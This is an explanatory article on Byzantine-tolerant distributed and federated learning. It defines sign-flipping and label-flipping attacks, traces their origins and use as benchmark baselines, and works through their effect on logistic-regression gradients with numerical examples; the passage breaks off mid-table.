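# Sign-flipping and label-flipping attacks as baseline tests of Byzantine-tolerant learning

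## What do experiments on Byzantine-tolerant learning test?

Byzantine-tolerant learning is the study of how to train one model on many computers when some of them may send false results. The computers share the work because the data are too large for one machine, or because the owners of the data (hospitals, banks, people with phones) will not hand them over, in which case it is called federated learning. In either case nobody checks each machine's arithmetic, so a broken or hostile machine can spoil the model for everyone. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed many defences and tested them against simulated attacks. Most of these tests include two very simple attacks. In sign flipping, a machine sends the negative of its correct result, and in label flipping, it computes correctly on examples with wrong labels.

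### One round of training

The usual set-up has one server, which holds the model, and n workers, which hold the training examples. The model is a long list of numbers θ. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the loss is a vector that points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training consists of many small steps in the opposite direction.

In distributed stochastic gradient descent, the server begins round t by sending the current model θₜ to all workers. Worker i picks B of its examples at random, averages the gradients of the loss over them and sends back the result, gᵢ. The number B is the batch size. The server then combines the n vectors and updates the model:

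θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training F is the average (1/n)(g₁ + … + gₙ), called mean aggregation. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes training in this form and adds a variation that many defences now use, in which each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its own past gradients, instead of its latest gradient. In federated learning, a worker often takes several steps alone and sends the total change in its copy of the model, which the server aggregates in the same way.

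### Byzantine workers

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport and colleagues described generals of the Byzantine army who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A Byzantine worker may send anything, and the cause need not be malice. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication as well as coordinated attacks.

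The model is deliberately harsh. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and every vector that the honest workers send, and they can collude. The model does limit their number f, or equivalently the fraction δ = f/n. No rule can help once f reaches n/2, because the server cannot tell which half is honest. Most work also assumes that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that if a different set of workers could turn Byzantine in each round, no algorithm could be guaranteed to converge to the optimum.

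Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. Four honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, whose mean is 1.0, so the server ought to lower the parameter. The fifth worker sends −24. The average of all five is now (4 − 24)/5 = −4, and the server takes a step four times too long in the wrong direction. Nor is there anything special about −4. To make the average equal any number U, the fifth worker sends 5U − 4. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version, in any number of dimensions and for any weighted sum in which every worker has a non-zero weight: one Byzantine worker can make the server adopt whatever vector it likes. (Hitting U exactly takes knowledge of the other vectors. Wrecking the model takes only a very large number.)

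### Aggregation rules that resist outliers

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a function whose output a minority of extreme vectors cannot move far. Four such rules recur in the experiments, and the five numbers above illustrate how each one works.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the ordinary median of the workers' values separately for each parameter. Here that gives 0.9.

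The **trimmed mean** drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1, it drops −24 and 1.4, and the remaining values average about 0.87.

**Krum** outputs one of the vectors it received. It scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score. In the example, each number has two neighbours to count, and Krum picks 0.9, which scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the score included all vectors, one Byzantine worker could send an enormous vector to shift the centre of the whole group, and a second could send that centre and be selected. Counting only near neighbours prevents this. Krum needs n to be at least 2f + 3. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. Practitioners tend to prefer it, although there was no proof that it is robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning*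 (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

**Centred clipping**, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's output, and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖)

It shortens any difference from v that is longer than a radius τ to length τ and then averages the differences, so no single worker can contribute more than τ/n to the step. With v = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the five numbers give 0.84.

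All four rules get the direction right, but none recovers the honest mean of 1.0. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because the server can only compare the vectors with one another, and when honest vectors are far apart, a false one among them can go undetected.

### Why honest workers disagree

Workers' gradients differ partly by chance, because each is computed on a random batch. Averaging over B examples divides the standard deviation of this noise by √B, so a batch of 100 gives a tenth of the noise of a single example.

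The rest comes from the data. If workers receive examples drawn at random from one distribution, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed), and the workers' gradients differ only by chance. If one worker holds mostly pictures of the digit 3 and another mostly 7s, their gradients differ however large the batches are. This is called heterogeneity. One measure of it, ξ, is the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the average of the honest workers' gradients. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, bound the average squared distance instead.

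Experimenters usually create the uneven split of data artificially. In a common method, used by Ruan and colleagues, a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution decides how much of each class a worker gets. The parameter α controls how uneven the split is. At α = 10 the workers hold similar data, and at α = 0.1 they hold quite distinct subsets. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) instead sorts a portion of the data by label and deals it out in that order. In real collaborations, the amount of data each worker holds can also be more uneven. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, uses skin-lesion images from six centres, of which the largest holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest 1.9%.

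Disagreement among honest workers can reduce a robust rule's accuracy even when there is no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in which each class was half the size of the one before, with 16 honest workers and a batch size of 1. The median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two largest classes. Most gradients in any round came from those two classes, and the rules treated the other gradients as outliers.

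### Gradient attacks and data poisoning

In a gradient attack (also called "model poisoning"), an attacker who controls a worker makes it ignore the protocol and send a vector of the attacker's choosing. In data poisoning, the worker follows the protocol but uses corrupted examples, so every vector it sends is the true gradient of some dataset. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, note that the Byzantine model includes data poisoning as a special case, since a worker that may send anything may also send the gradient of bad data. The converse does not hold, because a worker with poisoned data can send a particular vector, such as −24, only if some set of examples has that gradient at the current model.

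One reason to run both attacks is that sign flipping is a gradient attack and label flipping is data poisoning. According to *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), sign flipping tests whether a rule can cope with vectors that are geometrically out of place, while label flipping produces biased vectors that are harder to tell from honest ones when the data are uneven. In that paper's experiments, half of the attackers flip signs and the other half flip labels. The label flippers do more than poison data, however, because they also breach the protocol by multiplying their learning rates by a random factor between 0.1 and 2.1.

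### The layout of a standard experiment

Nearly all the experiments follow one pattern. The researchers take a standard set of labelled images, most often MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), and divide the training images among 10 to 25 simulated workers. They make f of the workers Byzantine, have them all use the same attack, choose one aggregation rule for the server and train for a fixed time. Then they measure test accuracy, the share of unseen images that the model classifies correctly. They repeat this with other attacks and rules.

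The 2022 study by Farhadkhani and colleagues has a typical setup but is larger than most. It used 15 workers with a batch size of 25 for MNIST, and 25 workers with a batch size of 50 for CIFAR-10. In the main results five workers are Byzantine, so δ is 1/3 for MNIST and 1/5 for CIFAR-10. The attacks were sign flipping, label flipping and two subtler gradient attacks, A Little Is Enough (ALIE) and inner product manipulation. The study tested eight robust or candidate robust rules and six momentum settings, with five random seeds for each configuration, in a total of 7,560 training runs. Other studies used different proportions of Byzantine workers: 4 of 17 in Ruan and colleagues, and 4 of 10 in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020).

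Experiments usually compare accuracy under attack with the accuracy of mean aggregation over the honest workers alone, which was 91.7% on CIFAR-10 for Allen-Zhu and colleagues. This baseline is sensible because it leaves out the Byzantine workers' data, which an attacked run cannot count on either. A comparison with a run in which every worker is honest combines the loss from missing data with the loss from the attack. Malkani separated the two by training a control without the attacking hospital. When the largest skin-image centre turned Byzantine, robust rules that give every hospital an equal vote lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its images were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack.

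Malkani also objects to the standard layout. Medical collaborations typically join three to six hospitals, whereas the benchmarks tend to have dozens of workers of equal size. This difference affects how the aggregation rules work. With four hospitals, Krum cannot tolerate even one Byzantine member, and the trimmed mean with f = 1 is identical to the median.

### Theorems and experiments

Most of these defences come with a theorem as well as an experiment, and the two support different claims. A common form of guarantee bounds the error of the aggregation rule by the spread of the honest vectors. If ḡ is the honest mean, then

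‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over honest workers)

must hold for every possible set of vectors and every possible choice of which n − f workers are honest. Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which this is true. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for 5 Byzantine workers of 25 and 2 for 4 of 10. The bound holds for sign flipping, label flipping and attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

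Theorems about whole training runs also hold only within their assumptions. The 2022 theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues covers any f below n/2, but it assumes IID data, a smooth loss and gradient noise of bounded variance. It guarantees that the true gradient becomes small, but it doesn't guarantee test accuracy. The original theorem for Krum is much more demanding. It requires the true gradient to be larger than the noise in one worker's gradient by a factor that depends on n and f, which is about 11 for 5 Byzantine workers of 25. If the noise from a single example is as large as the true gradient, each worker then needs a batch of at least 127 examples. The requirement is even harder to meet near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks towards zero.

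An experiment needs none of these assumptions and runs on the sort of model people actually train, but it tests a defence only against the attacks it includes. Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran Krum with 3 Byzantine workers out of 10, which is within its limit. The ideal accuracy was 91.7%, and Krum reached 83.5% under label flipping, 70.9% under sign flipping and 22.4% under ALIE. An experiment with only label flipping would have shown a loss of about eight points.

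There is also no agreed list of attacks to run. In *ByzFL*, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) complain that most results come from custom code with its own assumptions and measures, and they offer a software library as a common test bed. To compute its main score, "worst-case" accuracy, the library records the model's highest test accuracy during training under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. The user chooses the attacks, so the score covers only those attacks. Because the score uses the highest accuracy from each run, a model that learns well and then collapses under attack is still scored on its accuracy before the collapse.

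## How are sign flipping and label flipping defined, and why did they become standard tests?

"Sign flipping" and "label flipping" each refer to several attacks, so two papers can report results under the same name after running different attacks. The simplest version of each attack changes one step of an honest worker's procedure.

```
Honest worker
1  receive the model θ
2  pick B training examples (x, y) at random
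3  g ← average of ∇loss(θ; x, y) over the batch
4  send g

Sign flipping
1  receive the model θ
2  pick B training examples (x, y) at random
3  g ← average of ∇loss(θ; x, y) over the batch
4  send −g

Label flipping
1  receive the model θ
2  pick B training examples (x, y) at random
3  g ← average of ∇loss(θ; x, flip(y)) over the batch
4  send g
```

Here, flip is a rule that replaces a label with a wrong one. Allen-Zhu and colleagues define both attacks this way. Sign flipping works on any loss with a gradient, while label flipping needs a task with labels.

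### Variants of sign flipping

Line 4 is clear only when honest workers send plain gradients. If the defence uses momentum, an attacker can negate either the latest gradient or the momentum. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' version, honest workers send momentum and each sign flipper sends the negative of its gradient, which makes the false vectors noisier than the honest ones. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, show that if the newest gradient has weight η in the momentum, the noise variance settles at η/(2 − η) times that of a single gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues' main results include a setting with η = 0.01, where the noise in a flipped gradient has about 14 times the standard deviation of the noise in an honest momentum. A rule that compares distances, such as Krum, might reject such vectors for their noise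 alone. A negated momentum would have the same amount of noise as the honest vectors and would differ from them only in direction.

In federated learning, a worker takes several local steps before it reports, so it can flip the sign in two ways. It can train honestly and negate the total change at the end, or it can flip the gradient's sign at every step, so that it climbs the loss instead of descending. Suppose a single parameter θ has loss θ²/2, and therefore gradient θ, and starts at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. Ten honest steps bring θ to 0.35, a change of −0.65, so the worker reports +0.65. Ten flipped steps bring θ to 2.59, so the worker reports +1.59. The second report is larger because the gradient grows as the worker climbs. With one local step, both methods give +0.1.

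Many papers also multiply the negated vector by a constant. Plain averaging withstands far fewer of these scaled flips than unscaled ones. *RSA* (2018) includes the scaling in its definition of sign flipping and uses a factor of −4. In *Zeno++* (2019), the attacker sends −10g. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tried factors of −0.6 and −0.7, but they count this separately from sign flipping and call it the "safeguard attack", after their own defence.

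In *RSA*, the attack even differs between defences within the same experiment. Workers send their local copies of the model under the paper's proposed method, but send gradients under the rival methods. A sign flipper multiplies its message by −4 in either case. Suppose a parameter is 2.0 and an honest step would lower it to 1.9. Under a rival method, the sign flipper sends −4 times the gradient, which pushes the parameter up. Under the proposed method, it sends −4 × 1.9 = −7.6. That method moves the server's parameter by a fixed amount towards each worker's value, so the attacker pulls it down, in the same direction as the honest step. The experiment therefore compares the proposed method and its rivals under different attacks.

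"Bit flipping" sometimes means sign flipping. Computers usually store each number in 32 bits, one of which holds the sign. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, use the term for a hardware fault that inverts the sign bits, so that a worker sends −g. They make the fault worse by having all faulty workers send the same vector. This helps the attack against Krum, which favours vectors with close neighbours. If 8 of 20 workers are faulty, Krum adds up ten distances for each vector, and seven of them are zero for a vector sent by the faulty workers. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, list "Bit/Sign Flipping" as a single attack and leave out the copying. Elsewhere, bit flipping means corrupting any of the bits, which can change a number far more. For example, inverting the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7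 × 10³⁸.

Sign flipping is also easy to confuse with inner product manipulation (IPM). An IPM attacker sends a negative multiple of the honest workers' mean, so it has to know or estimate that mean. A sign flipper negates only the vector it computed itself, which keeps the noise of its own batch.

### Variants of label flipping

With two classes, numbered 0 and 1, the natural way to flip a label y is to replace it with 1 − y. For C classes, numbered 0 to C − 1, the usual extension replaces label l with C − 1 − l, which reverses the numbering. Fang and colleagues (2019) give this general form in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. *Zeno*, *Zeno++*, Allen-Zhu and colleagues and Farhadkhani and colleagues all use the ten-class version, 9 − l. Bolatov and colleagues instead add 5 to the label and take the remainder after division by 10. An attacker can also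 draw labels at random, or give each example the label to which the current model assigns the lowest probability.

Some attackers relabel only one class. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), the attacker picks a source class and a target class, such as dogs and cats, labels every dog as a cat and leaves all other labels unchanged.

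The table shows these rules applied to CIFAR-10, where cats are class 3 and deer are class 4. The last two columns show the share of an attacker's labels that are wrong when all classes are the same size.

| Rule | A cat becomes | A deer becomes | Wrong labels, 10 classes | Wrong labels, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C − 1 − l | a frog | a dog | 100% | 67% |
| l + 5, modulo C | a ship | a truck | 100% | 100% |
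| Random class | anything | anything | 90% | 67% |
| Least likely class | depends on the model | depends on the model | nearly 100% once the model is accurate | nearly 100% once the model is accurate |
| One source class to one target (dog to cat) | stays a cat | stays a deer | 10% | 33% |

When C is odd, reversing the class numbers leaves the middle class's label unchanged. With three classes, class 1 keeps its correct label, so a third of the attacker's examples are labeled correctly. A shift that is a multiple of C changes no labels at all, as with a shift of 5 and five classes. With two classes, a shift of 5 and the reversal both reduce to y → 1 − y.

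The rules also pair different classes. The reversal swaps deer with dogs, which look somewhat alike, and the shift swaps deer with trucks. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes the intuition that a flip succeeds more easily between classes with similar features, because the model learns the false label more readily. The results of Tolpegin and colleagues do not clearly support this. They chose pairs of classes by how often an unattacked model confused them in the CIFAR-10 test images. The model mistook 200 dogs for cats, 56 automobiles for trucks and 16 airplanes for birds. When 10% of workers were malicious, the share of the source class that the model recognised fell by 7.9 points for dogs, 6.0 for automobiles and 10.2 for airplanes, so the largest fall was in the pair that the unattacked model had confused least often.

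Random labels give the model no particular mistake to learn. Averaged over many examples, they push it towards giving every class the same probability. If the attacker draws the labels only once, the worker's dataset stays fixed and the model may eventually memorise some of the bad labels, which it can't do if the attacker draws new ones for every batch.

The least likely label depends on the current model, which every worker receives anyway. With two classes, this label is simply the opposite of the model's prediction. Where the prediction is wrong, the "flipped" label is therefore the true one, and an attacker who uses this rule early in training, when the model is often wrong, supplies many correct examples. The rule y → 1 − y doesn't have this weakness. (Attackers can go further and choose labels by optimisation, at a much higher cost in computation.)

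Relabelling a single class also serves a different purpose. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) defines label flipping as a targeted attack and gives the example of relabelling spam as non-spam. The attacker wants to cause one kind of error and would rather avoid other damage, which attracts attention. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. When 40% of the workers in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment labelled dogs as cats, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

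### Where the attacks came from

Label flipping is older than Byzantine-tolerant learning. In 2011, Battista Biggio and colleagues studied how support vector machines, then a common type of classifier, are affected when an adversary flips some of the training labels. All the data were in one place, not spread across workers. According to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, researchers first showed that the attack works in this centralised setting and later applied it to federated learning.

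Both ideas appeared in early work on robust aggregation rules. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an attacker that estimates the gradient accurately and sends the opposite vector, multiplied by a large factor. In 2018, Yin and colleagues tested the median and trimmed mean against workers that had replaced every digit label y with 9 − y. *Zeno* (2018, conference version 2019) includes both attacks in nearly their present form, although it calls them "failures" and calls the negated gradient "bit flipping".

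Later papers credit the attacks to different sources:

- Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and colleagues for both attacks, as do Li, Liu and Yi.
- Blades, a benchmark suite for federated learning, lists *RSA* as the source of sign flipping and Fang and colleagues as the source of label flipping.
- Bolatov and colleagues cite the papers that introduced Krum and the coordinate-wise median for sign flipping, and a paper by Karimireddy and colleagues on uneven data for label flipping.

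Two of the credited papers themselves draw on earlier work. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe their experimental set-up as very similar to that of *Zeno*, with additional attacks. Fang and colleagues present label flipping as an existing attack, which they run to show that their own is stronger. The citations are more useful for finding a definition than for tracing the history, and they can lead to different attacks. Blades cites *RSA*, where the attack multiplies a vector by −4, while Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who use the plain negative.

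### Why experimenters adopted them

Both attacks became standard tests partly because the attacker needs to know very little. Tolpegin and colleagues note that a label flipper need not know the overall distribution of the data, the model's structure or the loss function. Label flipping also doesn't require tampering with the training software, so someone without technical skill can do it, and it takes no more computation than honest training. A sign flipper must alter the software, but needs only its own gradient.

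Stronger attacks require much more information about the honest workers. In Fang and colleagues' attack on the median and trimmed mean, the attacker works out which way the honest workers would move each parameter, then sends values just beyond the honest extreme on the opposite side. This requires knowing every honest worker's vector. An attacker that sees only the workers it controls has to estimate the extremes, which Fang and colleagues do by going three to four standard deviations from the mean. A Little Is Enough (ALIE) also depends on the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients.

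The basic attacks also need no coordination, since each worker can act without knowing about the others, except for the copied vectors in *Zeno*. They also have almost nothing to tune. The result of the safeguard attack of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, depended heavily on the factor used. At −0.6, their defence caught no attackers and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.3%, but at −0.7 it caught some of them and accuracy did not fall. If such an attack fails, the defence may be good or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong value. Plain sign flipping has no such setting, and label flipping has only the choice of rule, so different groups can more easily run the same test.

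Both attacks also resemble faults that occur without an attacker. *Zeno* attributes negated gradients to hardware that corrupts the sign bits, and flipped labels to software failures as well as deliberate poisoning. Users can also mark spam as legitimate mail, by mistake or on purpose. Tolpegin and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users and soon produced racist language. Those users had no access to Microsoft's software and corrupted the chatbot only through the data they supplied.

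The attacks only loosely resemble real faults, however. A hardware fault is very unlikely to invert the sign of every parameter in every round and change nothing else. A programming error, such as adding the gradient instead of subtracting it, is a more plausible cause. Careless labelling usually mislabels some of a worker's examples, while the standard label-flipping attack mislabels all of them (or all except those in the middle class).

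Finally, researchers who propose a defence can use the attacks as a minimum test, and those who propose a new attack can use them as a baseline to beat, as Fang and colleagues did. Once a few well-known papers had reported results under both attacks, new papers had a reason to include them for comparison. When Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared their defence with *Zeno*, for example, they kept its attacks but left out the copying.

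### Use in 2026

Both attacks remain in use, and the definitions still differ. Bolatov and colleagues train a small network on MNIST with 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, so δ is 0.15. They sort the images by label before dividing them among the workers, so each worker has only a few kinds of digit. A sign-flipping worker sends the negative of its own gradient, and a label-flipping worker shifts each label by 5. They also test ALIE and a "mimic" attack, in which the Byzantine workers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest mean, which makes it a delayed form of IPM. The paper also tests its method on an artificial optimisation problem that has no labels, so label flipping does not apply there.

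Li, Liu and Yi use a larger fraction of Byzantine workers, 8 of 20, and run sign flipping, label flipping, IPM and ALIE. Their main experiment is a logistic regression with two classes, where reversing and shifting the labels are the same. The two methods differ in their further tests on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. To save bandwidth, each worker sends a compressed correction to the server's record of its momentum, keeping only the largest tenth of the entries, rather than the gradient or momentum itself. Sign flipping is therefore less clearly defined, because an attacker could negate the gradient, the momentum or the correction.

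*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, another paper from 2026, runs the two attacks together, and its label flippers also change their learning rates. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with results from plain label flipping alone.

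## What do the two attacks do to the gradient of a binary classifier?

On a single training example, sign flipping and label flipping both reverse the direction of the honest gradient and differ only in the magnitude of the gradient they produce. This is easy to derive for logistic regression, a standard binary classifier. The model takes an example, represented as a list of numbers x, and computes a score z = θ·x, the sum of those numbers weighted by the parameters θ. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability that the example belongs to the positive class. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 4 gives 98%.

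### One example

Write the label as s = +1 or s = −1. The margin is m = sz, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly, and σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the true label. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the derivative of m with respect to θ is sx. Multiplying them gives the honest gradient. A sign flipper negates this gradient. A label flipper replaces s with −s everywhere, including inside the margin, so m becomes −m.

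- Honest gradient: −s σ(−m) x
- Sign-flipped gradient: +s σ(−m) x
- Label-flipped gradient: +s σ(m) x

The honest and sign-flipped gradients have the same length, which is proportional to σ(−m), the probability the model gives to the wrong label. The length of the label-flipped gradient is proportional to σ(m), the probability the model gives to the true label. The label-flipped gradient is therefore σ(m)/σ(−m) = eᵐ times as long as the other two. The table gives lengths as multiples of the length of x.

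| Margin m | Honest or sign-flipped | Label-flipped | Ratio eᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 403 |

The two attacks produce the same gradient at m = 0. If training starts from θ = 0, every margin is zero, so the server cannot distinguish a sign flipper from a label flipper in the first round. As the model learns and margins grow, honest and sign-flipped gradients shrink together because there is less error left to correct. Label-flipped gradients instead grow towards the full length of x, because a model that assigns high probability to the true labels assigns low probability to the flipped ones.

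Label flipping is the weaker attack on examples that the model gets wrong, because the false label matches the model's prediction and leaves little loss to reduce. At m = −4, the gradient from a sign flipper is 55 times as large as the gradient from a label flipper.

Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the label-flipped gradient equals the honest gradient plus sx for any model. The distance between the two gradients on an example therefore never exceeds the length of x. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind for multi-class logistic regression and bases its analysis on that bound. No such bound exists for Byzantine workers in general, since they can send vectors of any size.

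### A batch of examples

Sign flipping also exactly reverses the average gradient of a batch, but label flipping does not, because it changes how much each example contributes to the average. The examples that the model gets wrong dominate an honest average, while those it gets right dominate a label-flipped one.

The difference can be large enough that a label flipper helps training. For example, on a batch of two positive examples, (1, 0) and (−1, 1), a model with θ = (2, 0) gives scores of 2 and −2, so it gets the first right and the second wrong.

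- The honest gradient is (0.38, −0.44).
- The sign-flipped gradient is (−0.38, 0.44).
- The label-flipped gradient is (0.38, 0.06).

The label-flipped gradient is only 58° from the honest one, so a small step against it lowers the honest loss. This happens because the second example's input points partly away from the first's, so lowering the first example's score raises the second's. When all the margins in a batch are equal, the two attacks again produce gradients that point in the same direction.

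### Sign flipping averaged over workers

Now suppose that the workers' data are IID and the server uses mean aggregation. Let ∇L be the gradient of the average loss over the whole distribution. Honest workers send ∇L on average, and sign flippers send −∇L, so the server receives on average

(1 − δ)∇L − δ∇L = (1 − 2δ)∇L

With one sign flipper among five workers, δ = 0.2 and the server's step is 0.6 times the honest one. This changes the average step as much as lowering the learning rate by 40%, and an operator who knew δ could undo it by raising the rate. Training has the same stationary points (where the average gradient is zero) as with no attack. The derivation doesn't depend on logistic regression, so it holds for any differentiable loss, as long as δ is below one half.

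### Label flipping as label smoothing

For label flipping it is easier to write the label as y = 1 for the positive class and y = 0 for the negative class. With p = σ(z), the honest gradient is (p − y)x, and a label flipper's gradient is (p − (1 − y))x. The average is

(1 − δ)(p − y)x + δ(p − (1 − y))x = (p − [(1 − 2δ)y + δ])x

This is the honest gradient with the target y replaced by (1 − 2δ)y + δ, so positive examples get the target 1 − δ instead of 1, and negative examples get δ instead of 0.

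Many practitioners soften their targets in this way on purpose, to stop a classifier from becoming overconfident. This technique, called label smoothing, takes a share ε of the target away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that randomly replacing labels gives the same expected targets. With two classes, the true class keeps 1 − ε/2, so a fraction δ of label flippers has the same average effect as smoothing with ε = 2δ. A common choice in image classification, ε = 0.1, corresponds to one label flipper among 20 workers.

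With δ = 0.2, a positive example whose label is not in doubt has a softened target of 0.8. The loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 0.8, which is a score of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The ratio eᵐ gives the same answer, because one label flipper balances four honest workers when it pushes four times as hard as each of them, so eᵐ = 4 and m = 1.39. The margin grows at m = 1, where the honest workers' combined push is 1.08 and the attacker's is 0.73, and shrinks at m = 2, where the values are 0.48 and 0.88. Under sign flipping, four honest workers always outweigh one attacker, so the margin never stops growing.

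After 1,000 steps on a single positive example with x = 1, starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the model's probability for the positive class is 0.990 with no attack, 0.983 under sign flipping and 0.800 under label flipping. All three models classify the example correctly, so test accuracy alone would show no damage from either attack.

Label flipping does not move the ideal decision boundary either. If an ambiguous input x has a true probability q of being positive, the share of positive labels there after flipping is (1 − 2δ)q + δ. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) starts from this formula. Subtracting one half gives (1 − 2δ)(q − ½), which has the same sign as q − ½ whenever δ is below one half. With δ = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.55 becomes 0.53, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. A model flexible enough to match these probabilities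 therefore still picks the truly more likely class for every input.

The lost confidence matters if a system acts on the probability itself. A spam filter that deletes a message only when the predicted probability of spam is at least 90% would delete nothing at δ = 0.2.

### Which part of the loss each attack weakens

The logistic loss is the sum of a part that ignores the label and a part that depends on it:

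log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = log(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) − m/2

Flipping the label changes the sign of m, which leaves the first term unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that every loss can be split this way and that the split is unique up to constants. The second term rewards a higher score for the true label without limit. The first counteracts this, since it grows as the score moves away from zero in either direction.

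With a fraction δ of attackers, the average losses are

- sign flipping: (1 − 2δ) log(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) − (1 − 2δ) m/2
- label flipping: log(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) − (1 − 2δ) m/2

Both attacks weaken the informative term of the gradient by the same factor. Sign flipping also weakens the opposing term by that factor, so the balance between the two is unchanged and training only slows down. Label flipping leaves the opposing term at full strength, which limits the model's confidence.

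If the server knew δ, which in practice it doesn't, it could cancel the effect by strengthening the informative term in advance. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) derives the necessary change as a negative amount of label smoothing. A classifier that needs no smoothing on clean data needs a strength of −2δ/(1 − 2δ) on flipped data, which is −2/3 at δ = 0.2. All workers would then train towards targets of 4/3 for positive examples and −1/3 for negative ones. Label flippers would apply the correction too, because they follow the protocol, so the average target for a positive example would be 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, the same as without flipping.

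### When the boundary does move

The ideal boundary stays the same only if the model can match the softened probabilities, has enough data to learn them, and the attack flips labels in both classes at the same rate.

Label flipping can shift the decision boundary when the model is too simple to fit the softened targets. At δ = 0.2, the scores that fit those targets all lie between −1.39 and 1.39, but a linear score grows without limit as x moves away from the boundary. A linear model therefore can't fit the targets everywhere, and its best fit can have a different boundary. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved an extreme version of this problem in 2008. As van Rooyen and colleagues restate the result, for any non-zero rate of random flips there is a dataset that a straight line separates perfectly, yet on which a linear model trained on the flipped labels does no better than guessing. The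 theorem covers the logistic loss and many other convex losses.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) gives the data behind this theorem, and the example applies directly to five workers. Each worker holds the same four positive examples: (1, 0), (0.05, −0.05) twice and (0.05, 0.25). Negating both an input and its label leaves the gradient unchanged, so half of the examples could equally be negative. The model has two parameters and no constant term. The parameters θ = (1, 0) classify all four examples correctly, but if one worker flips its labels, the average loss is lowest at about θ = (1.64, 2.60).

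| Example | Score at θ = (1, 0) | Score at θ = (1.64, 2.60) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| (0.05, −0.05), twice | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 0.05 | 0.73 |

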